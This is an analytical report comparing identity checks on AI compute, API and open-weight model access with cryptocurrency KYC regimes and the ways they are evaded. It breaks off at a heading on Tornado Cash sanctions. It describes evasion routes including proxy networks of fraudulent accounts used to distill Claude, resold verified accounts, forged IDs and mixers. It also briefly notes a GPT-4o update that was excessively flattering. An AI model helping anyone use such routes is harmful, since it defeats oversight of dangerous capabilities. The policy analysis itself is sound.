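# Can identity checks on AI computing and model access withstand decentralized evasion? Evidence from cryptocurrency

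## Identity checks, permissionless systems and the three points of access to AI

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule legally requires a business to identify its customers, verify their identities, screen them against official lists and monitor what they do. Banks have long followed such rules, which are meant to hinder money laundering and terrorist financing. In the 2020s the United States began to extend the idea to computing. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the effort to an executive order of January 2021 that directed the Commerce Department to write identity rules for American cloud companies with foreign customers. The order was aimed at hackers who used rented servers. By January 2024 the department had proposed a version that also covered foreigners who rent servers to train large AI models. Companies that sell access to AI models have added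 their own checks, and some proposals would also cover models that anyone can download.

Cryptocurrency offers the longest record of how identity checks work on open networks. Regulators have spent more than a decade imposing them on systems that anyone can use and that in some cases nobody runs. A bank can refuse to open an account for someone it cannot identify, but a program on a public blockchain may have no way to refuse anyone. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) described the core code of Tornado Cash, a program that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments, as beyond anyone's control, including its creators'. Whether identity checks can work for AI depends largely on whether an AI system is more like the bank or the blockchain program, and that differs according to whether the customer rents computing power, sends requests to a model on a company's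 servers, or downloads the model itself.

### The parts of a KYC rule

The American rule for banks is a useful example, and the table breaks it into seven steps. The steps follow *Customer identification program requirements for banks* and a nearby provision on monitoring, both in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online text of its regulations.

| Step | What a US bank must do | What the step presupposes |
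|---|---|---|
| Identify | Obtain a name, address, identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens the account | The customer wants something that the bank can withhold |
| Verify | Check the details against documents such as a passport, or against outside sources such as a credit bureau | A failed check has a consequence |
| Find the beneficial owner | Keep information on the people behind a company that holds an account | The company must answer or lose the account |
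| Screen | Compare the customer with government lists of known or suspected terrorists | The bank can act on a match |
| Monitor | Watch for suspicious transactions and update what it knows of the customer | The transactions pass through the bank |
| Report | Tell the government about suspicious activity | The state can punish a bank that stays silent |
| Keep records | Hold the identifying details for five years after the account closes | Someone is there to hold them |

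The beneficial owner is the person or parent company that ultimately owns or controls a customer. If a bank doesn't identify the beneficial owner, a person it would refuse can simply register a company and open an account in the company's name. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adopts the US Treasury definition, which covers any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least a quarter of it. Rules on AI tend to focus on the parent company instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US regulation of November 2026 makes some chip licences depend on where the ultimate parent of a data center's customer has its headquarters.

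Every row of the table depends on a business that stands between the customer and what the customer wants. That business is the obliged party, the person or company legally required to carry out the checks. The other steps depend on its power to refuse service, since few people would hand over a passport to a firm that had to serve them anyway. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering, makes refusal a duty. Under its standard, which CFATF's *Recommendation 10* reproduces for the Caribbean, a bank that cannot complete its checks must not open the account or perform the transaction, or must end the relationship, and should consider reporting the customer.

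The obliged party must also be someone the state can punish. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. A single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers, who split large cash transactions into sums below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

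The bank rule is looser than it looks in the table. A bank needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer. It may verify the details within a reasonable time after the account opens and let the customer use the account in the meantime, on terms the bank sets. This delay does limited harm in banking because the bank can close the account and still holds any money left in it. The same delay would defeat a check on a downloadable model, because the customer needs to download it only once.

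### Cryptocurrency for the newcomer

Cryptocurrency is digital money whose payments are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read and that a network of independent computers maintains, instead of in a bank's private ledger. A user holds coins in a wallet, which has a public address, similar to an account number, and a private key, which works like a password. With a self-hosted wallet, the user keeps the key and doesn't go through a company. A custodial exchange is a company that holds customers' coins and trades them for ordinary money or other coins. It can refuse a customer, as a bank can, so regulators began with exchanges.

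Cryptocurrency addresses do not contain names, but the ledger is permanent. Willett explains that once an observer links an address to a person, the observer can see that person's other transactions from that address. An exchange's customer records can provide the link, so an identity check at one company can expose transactions made elsewhere.

Some blockchain activity runs through smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that act automatically when a user sends them an instruction and pays the network's fee. Willett's opinion divides them into mutable contracts, which a person or group manages and can change, and immutable contracts, which nobody can alter or remove. A developer can make a mutable contract immutable but cannot reverse the change. A permissionless protocol is software of this kind that anyone can use without an account or approval. Most people reach a protocol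 through its front end, an ordinary website or app. Whoever runs the website can block a visitor or take the site down, but the underlying program keeps working for people who know how to send it instructions directly.

A mixer pools deposits so that nobody can match withdrawals to them. In Willett's example, a user pays 100 Ether into a pool and later withdraws 100 Ether to a fresh wallet. If that user is the only one in the pool, anybody can follow the money. If five users have each deposited the same amount, every withdrawal has five possible sources, and with thousands of users the money is untraceable for most purposes. A mixer can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The person withdrawing proves that one of the deposits is theirs without showing which. The same mathematics could in principle let an honest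 customer prove a fact about themselves without handing over their documents.

A stablecoin is a coin designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins hold reserves and can freeze coins at a given address. This lets them block transfers in a system where otherwise no one could.

The U.S. Treasury (2023) considers any decentralized finance service that does the work of a regulated financial institution to be subject to the same obligations, including identity checks, however decentralized it may be. But a legal obligation does not ensure that anyone is able to carry out the checks, and where a program is immutable, there may be no one who can.

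### Where someone could check a user of AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. It counts the first four as closed because the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine its output. For identity checks, the main distinction is between models that stay on a company's servers and models that leave them. Identity can also be checked at the hardware a model runs on, whoever made the model.

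Cloud companies rent out that hardware, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what such a company can learn about its customers without reading their code or data. It has their billing details and can measure how much computing they use. It can probably also tell whether a very large job is training a model or running one. Egan and Heim had been more doubtful that providers could tell the two apart, since both use a great deal of computing, and suggested looking at how the customer wants the chips networked. The provider cannot currently see what data goes into a training run or identify which model a customer is running. Allison and Triolo point out that a government would have to rely on customers' own statements for much of what it might want to know, such as how they test a model for safety.

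A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a chip that has crossed a border can't be taken back. This is Egan and Heim's main argument for controlling access through the cloud. But cutting off a customer stops only future work. It doesn't recover a model that has already been trained and copied elsewhere.

A vendor that offers its model through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model on the vendor's servers, sees considerably more, including the content of the requests, network addresses and payment details. It can therefore look for patterns across accounts that no single identity document would reveal. It can also ban a customer or change the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which outside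 testers found excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI put the earlier version back.

A vendor cannot take back text its model has already produced, and that text can be used to train other models. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Competitors can do it too, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to distill its model Claude. Banning a competitor's accounts after it has collected the outputs does not remove the copied ability.

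An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone with enough hardware can download and run. The developer, or the website that hosts the files, could ask for identification before the download. After that, users can modify the model, host it themselves or pass it on out of the developer's sight, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes. The developer also can't repair a fault in copies already downloaded unless downstream developers choose to adopt an update, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode, in which OpenAI could withdraw the faulty update, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month and could not have been withdrawn.

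Many people who download a large model will still need to rent machines to run it, so they will face a cloud provider's identity check. That check establishes who the customer is, but not whether they are running a model with its safeguards removed.

### Three forms of decentralized evasion

Decentralized evasion means avoiding an identity check by using a system with no operator, many replaceable middlemen, or copies that cannot be recalled. Each form weakens a different part of the know-your-customer (KYC) rule, and a remedy for one may not work against another.

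If a system has no operator, the law has no one to hold responsible for checking identities. An immutable smart contract is the clearest example, because the blockchain's computers run it for anyone who pays the fee and nobody is there to ask for a passport or be fined for not asking. AI is only partly comparable, since model weights can't run without hardware and hardware has an owner, although that owner may be the person the check was meant to stop.

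Middlemen do not change who must check identity, but they make the results unreliable, because the vendor verifies an account holder and somebody else uses the account. In China, these resellers of API access are called "transfer stations"; this report calls them relay services. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed traffic from laboratories with that of unrelated customers. Whenever the company banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic could still refuse service throughout, but each refusal set the network's operators back very little.

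A developer can control who gets a model's weights only until it first releases them. It may vet the first person to download them, but that person can then give copies to others without its approval. Publishing weights is like making a smart contract immutable, because developers cannot reverse either decision. However, an immutable contract sits at a known address and every use of it appears on the public ledger, whereas copies of a model can run on private machines that nobody has listed. In that respect, open weights are harder to police than the cryptocurrency systems that courts and regulators have struggled with.

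One form can also lead to another. Anthropic warns that if a laboratory distils a model through middlemen and then publishes the resulting model, the extracted abilities spread beyond any single government's control. A single failure of the vendor's identity check at the account would then have lasting effects.

### Four tests of success

People want different things from identity checks, so whether the checks "survive" evasion depends on which of four tests we apply.

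The most demanding test is whether a check stops a determined state. States can wait, pay for intermediaries and absorb losses that would ruin a private criminal. They also change their methods. According to Willett's opinion, North Korea put 21 percent of its illicit cryptocurrency through mixers in 2019, 42 percent in 2020 and more than 65 percent in 2021. AI export controls have to meet this test because they target foreign governments and the companies that might serve them.

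A check may fail against states and still stop ordinary criminals, who have less money and often less skill. The *International AI Safety Report* makes this distinction for open-weight models. Removing a model from a hosting platform is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. How useful such a partial barrier is depends on the potential harm. Blocking nine in ten malicious users is a good result for a bank trying to prevent fraud, but a poor one for a system that could help a single user cause a catastrophe.

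Some checks make evasion slower and more expensive without preventing it. Evaders may have to pay for shell companies, purchased accounts or middlemen, and delay matters in a field where a model can be outdated within months. Whether the added cost deters them depends more on its proportion to what they stand to gain than on its absolute size. A reseller's markup that would deter a hobbyist is trivial to a laboratory that would otherwise spend millions on training.

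The last test is whether a check leaves evidence for investigators, and a check can pass it after failing all the others. Heim and colleagues list attributing incidents afterwards as one of the main purposes of keeping records on cloud customers. False accounts did get through at Anthropic, but the company says it used request metadata to trace the accounts in one campaign to specific researchers at DeepSeek, one of the three laboratories it accused. Cryptocurrency's public ledger also gives investigators evidence, which remains available for years because nobody can delete an entry. A model that runs on its user's own machine sends no comparable record to anyone.

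## Identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and the trade that goes around them

### How exchanges became obliged parties

American regulators first dealt with cryptocurrency by applying existing rules. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, set out its position in March 2013. FinCEN (2013) divided the people who handle virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. A user obtains it to buy goods or services and has no duty to register, report or keep records. An exchanger trades it for ordinary money or other virtual currency as a business. An administrator issues a currency and can take it out of circulation. Exchangers and administrators count as money transmitters, like Western Union, because the legal definition covers anyone who accepts and transmits a substitute for currency.

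Bitcoin has no administrator, so in practice the duties fell on exchangers. In May 2019 FinCEN extended the reasoning to wallets. A company that holds customers' coins (a "hosted wallet provider") is a money transmitter, but a person who spends coins from a self-hosted wallet on their own purchases is not. To tell the two apart, FinCEN considers who owns the coins, where they are held, whether the owner deals directly with the payment network, and whether the company in the middle has total independent control over the coins. A company that holds only one of the two keys needed to move the coins lacks that control, and it is not a transmitter if it does nothing more.

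The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) did the same internationally. It amended its standards in October 2018 and added detailed requirements in June 2019 for what it calls virtual asset service providers, mainly exchanges and companies that hold coins for others. FATF expects governments to license or register these companies, which must identify their customers, keep records for at least five years and report suspicious transactions. FATF's *Updated Guidance* (2021) sets the threshold for identity checks on one-off transactions at 1,000 dollars or euros. FATF had lowered the threshold for cryptocurrency because of the laundering risk and because transfers cross borders easily.

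### One payment under the Travel Rule

A bank that wires money abroad must send the names of the payer and payee with it. The Travel Rule applies this requirement to cryptocurrency. Suppose Anna, a customer of an exchange in Germany, wants to send €2,000 worth of Ether to Bo, a customer of an exchange in Singapore.

Anna's exchange verified her identity when she opened the account. It now asks her for Bo's name and wallet address. It then has to work out whether an exchange or a private person controls the address, because both kinds of address look the same. In 2021 FATF knew of no proven method that could always identify the exchange behind an address from the address alone. If Anna's exchange learns that the address belongs to the exchange in Singapore, it must consider whether it can trust that company with Anna's data and check Bo's name against sanctions lists.

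Under the FATF standard, Anna's exchange then sends her verified name, her account number or wallet address, and one further identifier, such as her home address or her date and place of birth. It also sends Bo's name and wallet address, which it doesn't have to verify. The exchange in Singapore checks Bo's details against its own records and screens Anna's name in turn.

All of this must happen before or at the same time as the payment, but it happens on a separate channel. The blockchain will deliver the Ether without the names. The receiving exchange can't stop the coins from arriving and can only decide whether to credit them to Bo. FATF suggests that it hold them in its own wallet until it finishes screening. Under the European Union's regulation on transfers of funds and crypto-assets, an exchange that notices missing details must reject or return the payment, or ask for the details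 before it releases the coins. If another exchange repeatedly fails to supply them, the receiving exchange must take steps that can end in cutting that exchange off.

The thresholds vary by jurisdiction:

| | FATF standard | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details must travel | Above 1,000 dollars or euros, if a country adopts a threshold | At any amount | From $3,000 |
| Smaller payments | Names and wallet addresses, which the exchange need not verify unless it is suspicious | Same as for large payments | No duty to pass on details |
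| Self-hosted wallet on the other side | The exchange collects both parties' details from its own customer | The same, and above €1,000 it assesses whether the customer controls the wallet | No separate rule |

If Bo keeps his Ether in a self-hosted wallet, nobody receives Anna's details or confirms his. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2021), FATF's 2019 guidance did not apply the Travel Rule to such payments, but its 2021 guidance did, with adaptations. The exchange now asks Anna for both sets of details and keeps them on file, so all it knows about Bo is what she has said. For payments above €1,000, European exchanges must also assess whether the wallet is Anna's own. This stops her from passing off a stranger's wallet as hers but gives the exchange no information about the stranger.

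Once the Ether is in Bo's wallet, he can send it to another self-hosted wallet without involving any obliged party. In its July update on virtual assets, FATF (2026) calls this "a structural gap" in the rules.

The United States tried to narrow the gap in December 2020, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration. FinCEN proposed that banks and exchanges report customers' transactions above $10,000 with self-hosted wallets, as banks already do with cash. For transactions above $3,000, they would have had to record the other party's name and physical address. The Treasury initially allowed 15 days for comments, over the Christmas holidays, and thousands of people objected. Some pointed out that the other party might be a smart contract, which has no name or street address. Others worried that the records would expose people's other payments on the public ledger. FinCEN extended the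 deadline but never adopted the rule.

The European Union has been stricter about accounts than about wallets. From 10 July 2027, a separate anti-money-laundering regulation will forbid exchanges from keeping anonymous accounts, or accounts that obscure transactions through coins designed for anonymity. The ban applies to companies that hold coins for others, so keeping such coins in a self-hosted wallet does not break it. The rules for wallets may still change, because the transfer regulation requires the European Commission to report by 30 June 2027 on whether to limit or prohibit transfers involving self-hosted addresses.

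### Adoption on paper and in practice

In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83 percent) reported that they had passed a Travel Rule law, up from 85 of 117 (73 percent) a year earlier. The percentage rose partly because fewer jurisdictions answered the question. FATF did not verify the answers. It also left out jurisdictions that had not decided how to treat the industry, and 58 of the 205 in its network did not respond to the survey.

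Of the 91 jurisdictions with Travel Rule laws, 55 had not yet issued a finding or directive or taken any other supervisory action over the rule. (FATF's summary calls this "almost half", but 55 of 91 is 60 percent.) FATF suggests that many of the laws are new and that supervisors are still setting up. Its formal assessments, which don't rely on governments' own accounts, also show lower compliance. Of the 149 jurisdictions assessed on the preventive measures that include the Travel Rule, 43 met or mostly met the standard. Some of those assessments are several years old and may miss recent laws.

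Patchy adoption weakens the Travel Rule more than it would an ordinary identity check, because the rule needs a willing exchange at each end of a payment. A bank can check its own customers whatever other banks do. But if an exchange sends Anna's details to a country without the rule, there may be no system there to receive them. The sending exchange must then either refuse the payment or send it anyway, and FATF leaves that choice largely to the sending exchange's own assessment of risk.

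An outright ban hasn't proved simpler. Of the jurisdictions that answered the question, 33 prohibit some or all of the industry, and FATF warns that a prohibition is hard to make effective unless the authorities look for businesses that ignore it.

### Binance and the effect of enforcement

The most important test of enforcement against a single company is Binance, which Changpeng Zhao founded in 2017 and which soon became the largest exchange in the world. For years it let people open an account with only an email address and withdraw up to two bitcoin a day. It officially closed its main platform to Americans in 2019, but according to the US Justice Department, it helped some of its biggest American customers stay by disguising where they were, including through accounts in the names of foreign companies whose beneficial owners it knew.

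In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to operating as an unlicensed money transmitter, failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program and violating sanctions law. It agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. FinCEN found that the company had failed to report well over 100,000 suspicious transactions. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

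In August 2021, Binance announced that every customer would have to prove their identity. This was more than two years before its guilty plea, while American investigators were at work and regulators in several other countries were issuing public warnings. The prospect of punishment seems to have driven much of this change, as it did in American banking after the Bank of Boston penalty of 1985. The settlement later required Binance to accept outside monitors and leave the American market completely.

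It is harder to show that criminals lost access. In November 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported that at least $408 million in the stablecoin Tether had flowed from Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, to accounts at Binance between July 2024 and July 2025. American authorities say that Huione laundered money for scam operations and North Korean hackers. Binance had already pleaded guilty by then and had monitors in place. The owners of the receiving accounts had presumably passed an identity check. Either some of them were not who they appeared to be, or the exchange knew their names and didn't act on what their transactions showed, in which case it carried out the early steps of the KYC rule but failed at monitoring.

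### ShapeShift stops being an exchange

ShapeShift responded to the same pressure by changing its business so that the duty no longer seemed to apply. Erik Voorhees started the company in 2014 as a quick way to swap one cryptocurrency for another. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, customers always traded with ShapeShift itself rather than with each other, and the company advertised itself as a "vending machine" for crypto. At its peak it offered at least 79 coins. It didn't deal in ordinary money, and customers didn't need an account. BreakerMag's *Is Erik Voorhees a Two-Faced Villain* (2018) describes its almost complete anonymity as its main attraction.

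In September 2018 Voorhees, a prominent critic of financial surveillance, announced a membership program for customers who verified their identities. Members got discounts and a transaction history. Membership was optional at first, but the company said it would soon become mandatory. Part of the background emerged seven years later, when the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2025), announced a settlement over trades that ShapeShift had made between December 2016 and October 2018 with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. WorldECR's *Defunct crypto exchange ShapeShift settles US sanctions violations for $750,000* (2025) counts 17,183 transactions worth $12.57 million. Protos' *ShapeShift pays $750K fine over more than 17,000 possible sanctions violations* reports that the company had been collecting users' network addresses, which indicated where they were, but began screening them only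 after the Treasury sent it a subpoena.

ShapeShift's checks lasted a little over two years. On 6 January 2021 the company announced that it would stop trading with its customers and send their orders to decentralized exchanges instead. These are permissionless protocols on which users swap coins directly from their own wallets through smart contracts. The Defiant's *ShapeShift Embraces DeFi, Axes KYC* quotes a post by Voorhees saying that users "no longer need to provide personally identifying information to us". ShapeShift argued that it was no longer a financial intermediary because it no longer held anyone's coins or took the other side of a trade. CriptoNoticias quotes Voorhees as calling it a technology company that provided a software interface. Voorhees told CoinDesk (2021) that ShapeShift could now open in "more jurisdictions, not fewer", as it removed itself from regulated activity.

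For customers, the service was much the same as before, except that at first it handled only Ether and other coins on the Ethereum blockchain, with Bitcoin planned within the quarter. Legally, the company had moved to the other side of FinCEN's line. Later in 2021 it began to dissolve itself and hand the software to its token holders.

ShapeShift's two later settlements both concerned the old business. OFAC accepted $750,000 where the base penalty would have been $39.5 million, partly because the company had cooperated and no longer operated. The SEC's case, which ended in a $275,000 penalty in 2024, covered the years in which ShapeShift bought and sold coins itself. Neither tested whether the new arrangement was free of KYC duties, so Voorhees's legal theory went unchallenged without being upheld. ("Who can be held responsible when no company runs the system" takes up that dispute.)

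The case shows that when a duty depends on what a company does, the company has a reason to stop doing it. This only works if software can take over the task. A smart contract can swap Ether for another coin, but it can't pay dollars into a bank account.

### The routes around the checks

Most people who want to avoid an exchange's checks can use an exchange that checks less. FATF's 2026 update describes offshore exchanges that look for customers in countries where they have no licence and advise those customers to disguise their location or supply false information. Lower compliance costs let these exchanges charge less than their licensed competitors, so they also attract people who aren't trying to avoid the checks. In response, 39 of the 114 jurisdictions that answered FATF's question now require at least some foreign exchanges to register if they serve local customers. Governments have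 also issued public warnings, had apps removed from app stores and cut offshore exchanges off from local banks.

Some offshore exchanges depend on licensed ones. They open an account at a licensed exchange, pretend to be an ordinary customer and run their own customers' trades through it. FATF calls this a nested arrangement. Nesting can be legitimate if the licensed exchange knows about it and has checked how the offshore exchange treats its own customers. Otherwise the licensed exchange has verified only the account holder and doesn't know how many people are trading through the account. The relay services that resell access to AI models have the same structure.

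In a smaller version of the trade, individuals with clean records pass the check and then sell their accounts, rent them out or lend them to relatives or employers. Privacy Affairs, a website that surveys criminal marketplaces, found verified accounts at well-known exchanges on sale in 2021 for roughly $300 to $800. These were asking prices in a market full of fraud, so they don't show how many of the accounts worked or for how long. Still, a verified identity seems cheap compared with the sums a launderer moves. Police have also found the method in large cases. In June 2025 Spain's Guardia Civil broke up an investment fraud ring that had allegedly laundered about €460 million from more than 5,000 victims, partly through exchange accounts in different people's names.

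People also open accounts with forged documents. In 2024 the news site 404 Media paid $15 for a computer-generated picture of an identity card and used it to pass the identity check at OKX, a large exchange. A forgery that passes one automated check may fail a later one, whereas a person who has sold their account can show their face again and answer questions if the exchange asks.

Traders can avoid exchanges altogether by using over-the-counter brokers, who buy and sell coins directly, often in large amounts, and may pay in cash or through bank accounts in another country. Many are licensed businesses that serve legitimate needs. Others ask few questions, and launderers find them particularly useful as a last step because they can supply money that is ready to spend. FATF reports that networks evading sanctions have been moving from domestic exchanges towards offshore brokers like these.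 Huione connected such brokers with scam operations and underground banks. FATF cites findings that Huione laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. Cambodia, its home country, still had no Travel Rule law in 2026.

A cross-chain swap exchanges a coin on one blockchain for a coin on another. Some swap services are companies, and others are protocols that require no account. The swap rarely destroys the trail, since both ledgers remain public, but an investigator has to match the payment on one ledger with the payment on the other. A launderer who repeats the process through thousands of wallets can move funds faster than investigators can match the payments.

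### What happened to the money stolen from Bybit

The hackers who robbed Bybit, a large exchange based in Dubai, used most of these routes. On 21 February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion in Ether and related coins. They had tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff signed away control of a wallet while their screens showed a routine payment. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea five days later. The thieves never needed an account at Bybit, so its checks on its own customers were irrelevant. Identity checks could matter only afterward, when the thieves tried to use the money elsewhere.

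Anyone could see the stolen coins from the start, and Bybit offered a reward to anyone who helped freeze them. The thieves relied on speed, and within weeks they had converted most of the Ether into bitcoin, chiefly through THORChain, a cross-chain protocol whose independent operators run it without identity checks. A few operators voted to halt trading in Ether, but others quickly reversed the decision. Some of the money also went through eXch, a swap service that required no identification and at first refused Bybit's requests for help. eXch announced its closure in April 2025, and German police then seized its servers and €34 million in cryptocurrency.

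Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published running counts of where the money was, as a share of the total:

| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | "Gone dark" | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 21 April | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

The share of the money that investigators could not trace fell in March, when they picked up a trail they had lost, and then rose sharply. By April much of that untraced money had passed through mixers and on to informal brokers. The frozen share barely changed. Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action* reproduces a June 2025 statement in which FATF said that 3.8 percent of the money had been recovered. That is about $55 million of the $1.46 billion that FATF says was stolen. FATF's July 2026 update gives no newer figure.

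"Traceable" means only that investigators could identify the wallets that held the coins, which in April were mostly bitcoin spread over tens of thousands of addresses. No company can freeze bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet, so tracing would help only if the thieves brought the coins to a business that recognized them and was willing to block them. In the first months, the checks did little against a determined state except slow the thieves down and force them to use more middlemen. The checks also left an unusually detailed record, but the people it points to are in North Korea and out of reach.

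### Tracing, freezing and the need to cash out

The same record has worked better against criminals who live where the police can reach them. In 2016 a hacker stole nearly 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. Over the following years he and his wife moved part of it through many accounts, some under invented names, and lost access to several when an exchange asked for identification they could not supply. Most of the bitcoin sat untouched because it was hard to spend. Investigators traced some of what had moved to accounts in the couple's real names. In February 2022 the Justice Department arrested them and seized about 94,000 of the bitcoin, by then worth $3.6 billion.

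Two features of cryptocurrency gave the investigators this second chance. The ledger is permanent, so a mistake made in 2017 is still there in 2022, when better tools or a new informant may explain it. And a thief who wants to spend the proceeds usually has to convert them into ordinary money. This step, the cash-out, leads back to businesses that regulators can reach. Their customer records can supply the missing name, which matters because in 2021 FATF knew of no proven way to identify the owner of a self-hosted wallet precisely in all circumstances. Suspicious activity reports can also help. According to FATF's 2021 guidance, reports from banks and exchanges helped American investigators identify wallets belonging to BTC-e, an exchange that handled the proceeds of ransomware and drug sales, and act against it in 2017.

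The chance shrinks as more things become payable in cryptocurrency. A sanctioned company that buys drone parts from a supplier who accepts stablecoins may never need to cash out. The supplier may, but by then the coins are another transaction removed from the crime, and the supplier may be in a country that doesn't require identity checks.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze coins, which gives the authorities another point of control. The smart contract that records who holds a stablecoin usually includes a blacklist, and once the issuer adds an address, the coins there can no longer move. Some issuers can also destroy the frozen coins and create replacements for the victim or the police. Issuers can freeze coins wherever the holder lives and without knowing the holder's name, so a freeze can reach a self-hosted wallet that no identity check covers. The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July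 2025, requires the issuers licensed under it to be able to freeze and destroy coins on a lawful order.

A freeze has to come before the coins move on. The Bybit thieves converted almost everything into coins that have no issuer and so no blacklist. FATF describes how, after an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the Huione conglomerate, Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin and marketed it as immune to freezing. Such a coin is useful only if other people accept it, and most prefer the established ones. In the statement that accompanied the July update, FATF (2026) said that most identified illicit activity on blockchains now involves stablecoins. Criminals evidently accept some risk of a freeze in return for a steady value and many people willing to trade.

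### How much illicit money there is

Most public estimates of crime in cryptocurrency come from companies that sell tools to detect it. Chainalysis and TRM Labs, two of the largest, supply tracing software to exchanges, banks and police forces. Chainalysis estimated that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, and TRM Labs estimated illicit volume at $158 billion. Both reported steep rises on the previous year, which they attributed largely to sanctioned Russian networks. The firms have a commercial interest in showing that the problem is large and that their products can find it. They also sell to the cryptocurrency industry, which welcomes their other published estimate, that crime accounts for only about one percent of all activity. These interests don't make the figures false, and nobody else has comparable data. But the similarity of the two totals is weaker evidence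 of their accuracy than it seems, because the firms use similar methods and neither publishes all the labels behind its total.

The method adds up what was received by addresses that a firm has already connected to a crime. The total grows as the firm discovers more addresses, so early figures tend to be low. Chainalysis first estimated illicit receipts for 2024 at $40.9 billion and later raised the figure by more than a third. The figures also depend on how payments are categorized. The FATF statement of June 2025 refers to about $51 billion in 2024 from fraud and scams alone, which is more than Chainalysis had initially counted for all crime. And a large part of the 2025 increase comes from payments that are illicit because a government has sanctioned the people making them. The total will therefore rise when governments sanction a busy payment network, even if nobody has changed their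 behavior.

In the American prosecution of Roman Sterlingov, whom a jury convicted in 2024 of running a bitcoin mixer, a Chainalysis witness testified that she knew of no scientific evidence for the accuracy of the company's main tracing program. The judge still admitted the analysis because other evidence supported it. This is a reasonable way to treat tracing in general, which is a good source of leads and becomes strong evidence when an exchange's records or a seized computer confirms it.

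Data on self-hosted wallets are worse. FATF once tried to measure how much money moves directly between them but could not give definitive figures, because figures from the companies it consulted differed so widely. In 2026, only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collected such data. No estimate can therefore settle whether identity checks at exchanges have reduced crime or moved it to places where fewer people measure it. The totals also miss successful evasion. If someone launders money through a bought account in a real person's name, and no firm has connected that money to a crime, the statistics count it as ordinary trade.

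## The sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program with no operator

Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs on Ethereum and several other blockchains without any company taking custody of the coins. Its developers, who included Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, released it in 2019. In 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, they made its pools, the smart contracts that hold the deposits, immutable. When the US government concluded that North Korea was laundering stolen money through the mixer, there was no operator it could require to check users' identities, so it banned dealings with the program.

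### How the mixer works

Each pool accepts deposits of a single size. On Ethereum the four main pools take 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 Ether. If users could deposit any amount, an observer would easily match a deposit of 7.31 Ether to its withdrawal.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes the steps. Before a deposit, the user's software picks a random secret number and computes a commitment, a scrambled version of the number from which nobody can work out the original. The user sends the commitment with the coins, and the contract adds it to a public list of all deposits to that pool.

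When a user withdraws, their software produces a zero-knowledge proof that they know the secret behind one of the commitments on the list, without showing which one. The software also derives a one-time serial number from the secret. Nobody can match this number to a commitment, but the contract rejects any number it has already received, so a user can't withdraw the same deposit twice. If the proof is valid, the contract sends the coins to whatever address the user chose, usually a new wallet.

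A new wallet is empty, so it can't pay the network's fee for the withdrawal. If the user funds it from an old wallet, the payment links the two wallets. Most users therefore go through a relayer, a third party who submits the withdrawal, pays the fee and keeps a small share of the coins. The relayer sees only the proof and never controls the money.

The cryptography hides a user only among the other people who have used the same pool. Suppose Mara deposits 1 Ether into a pool in which nine other people have made one deposit each. A week later, 1 Ether leaves for a new wallet. An observer who guesses that the wallet is Mara's has a one in ten chance of being right. If four of the others withdrew to the wallets they had deposited from, the observer can rule them out, and the chance rises to one in six. With 1,000 depositors the chance is one in 1,000, and it is still only one in 600 if the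 observer can rule out 400 of them.

A thief with a large sum needs other users even more. Mixing 500 Ether in the 100-Ether pool takes five deposits. If the pool has received only ten deposits in all, half are the thief's, and investigators can treat each withdrawal as having an even chance of being stolen money. If it has received 1,000, the thief's five are half a percent. Launderers therefore depend on other people, most of them honest, continuing to use the pool.

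### What the Treasury banned and who complied

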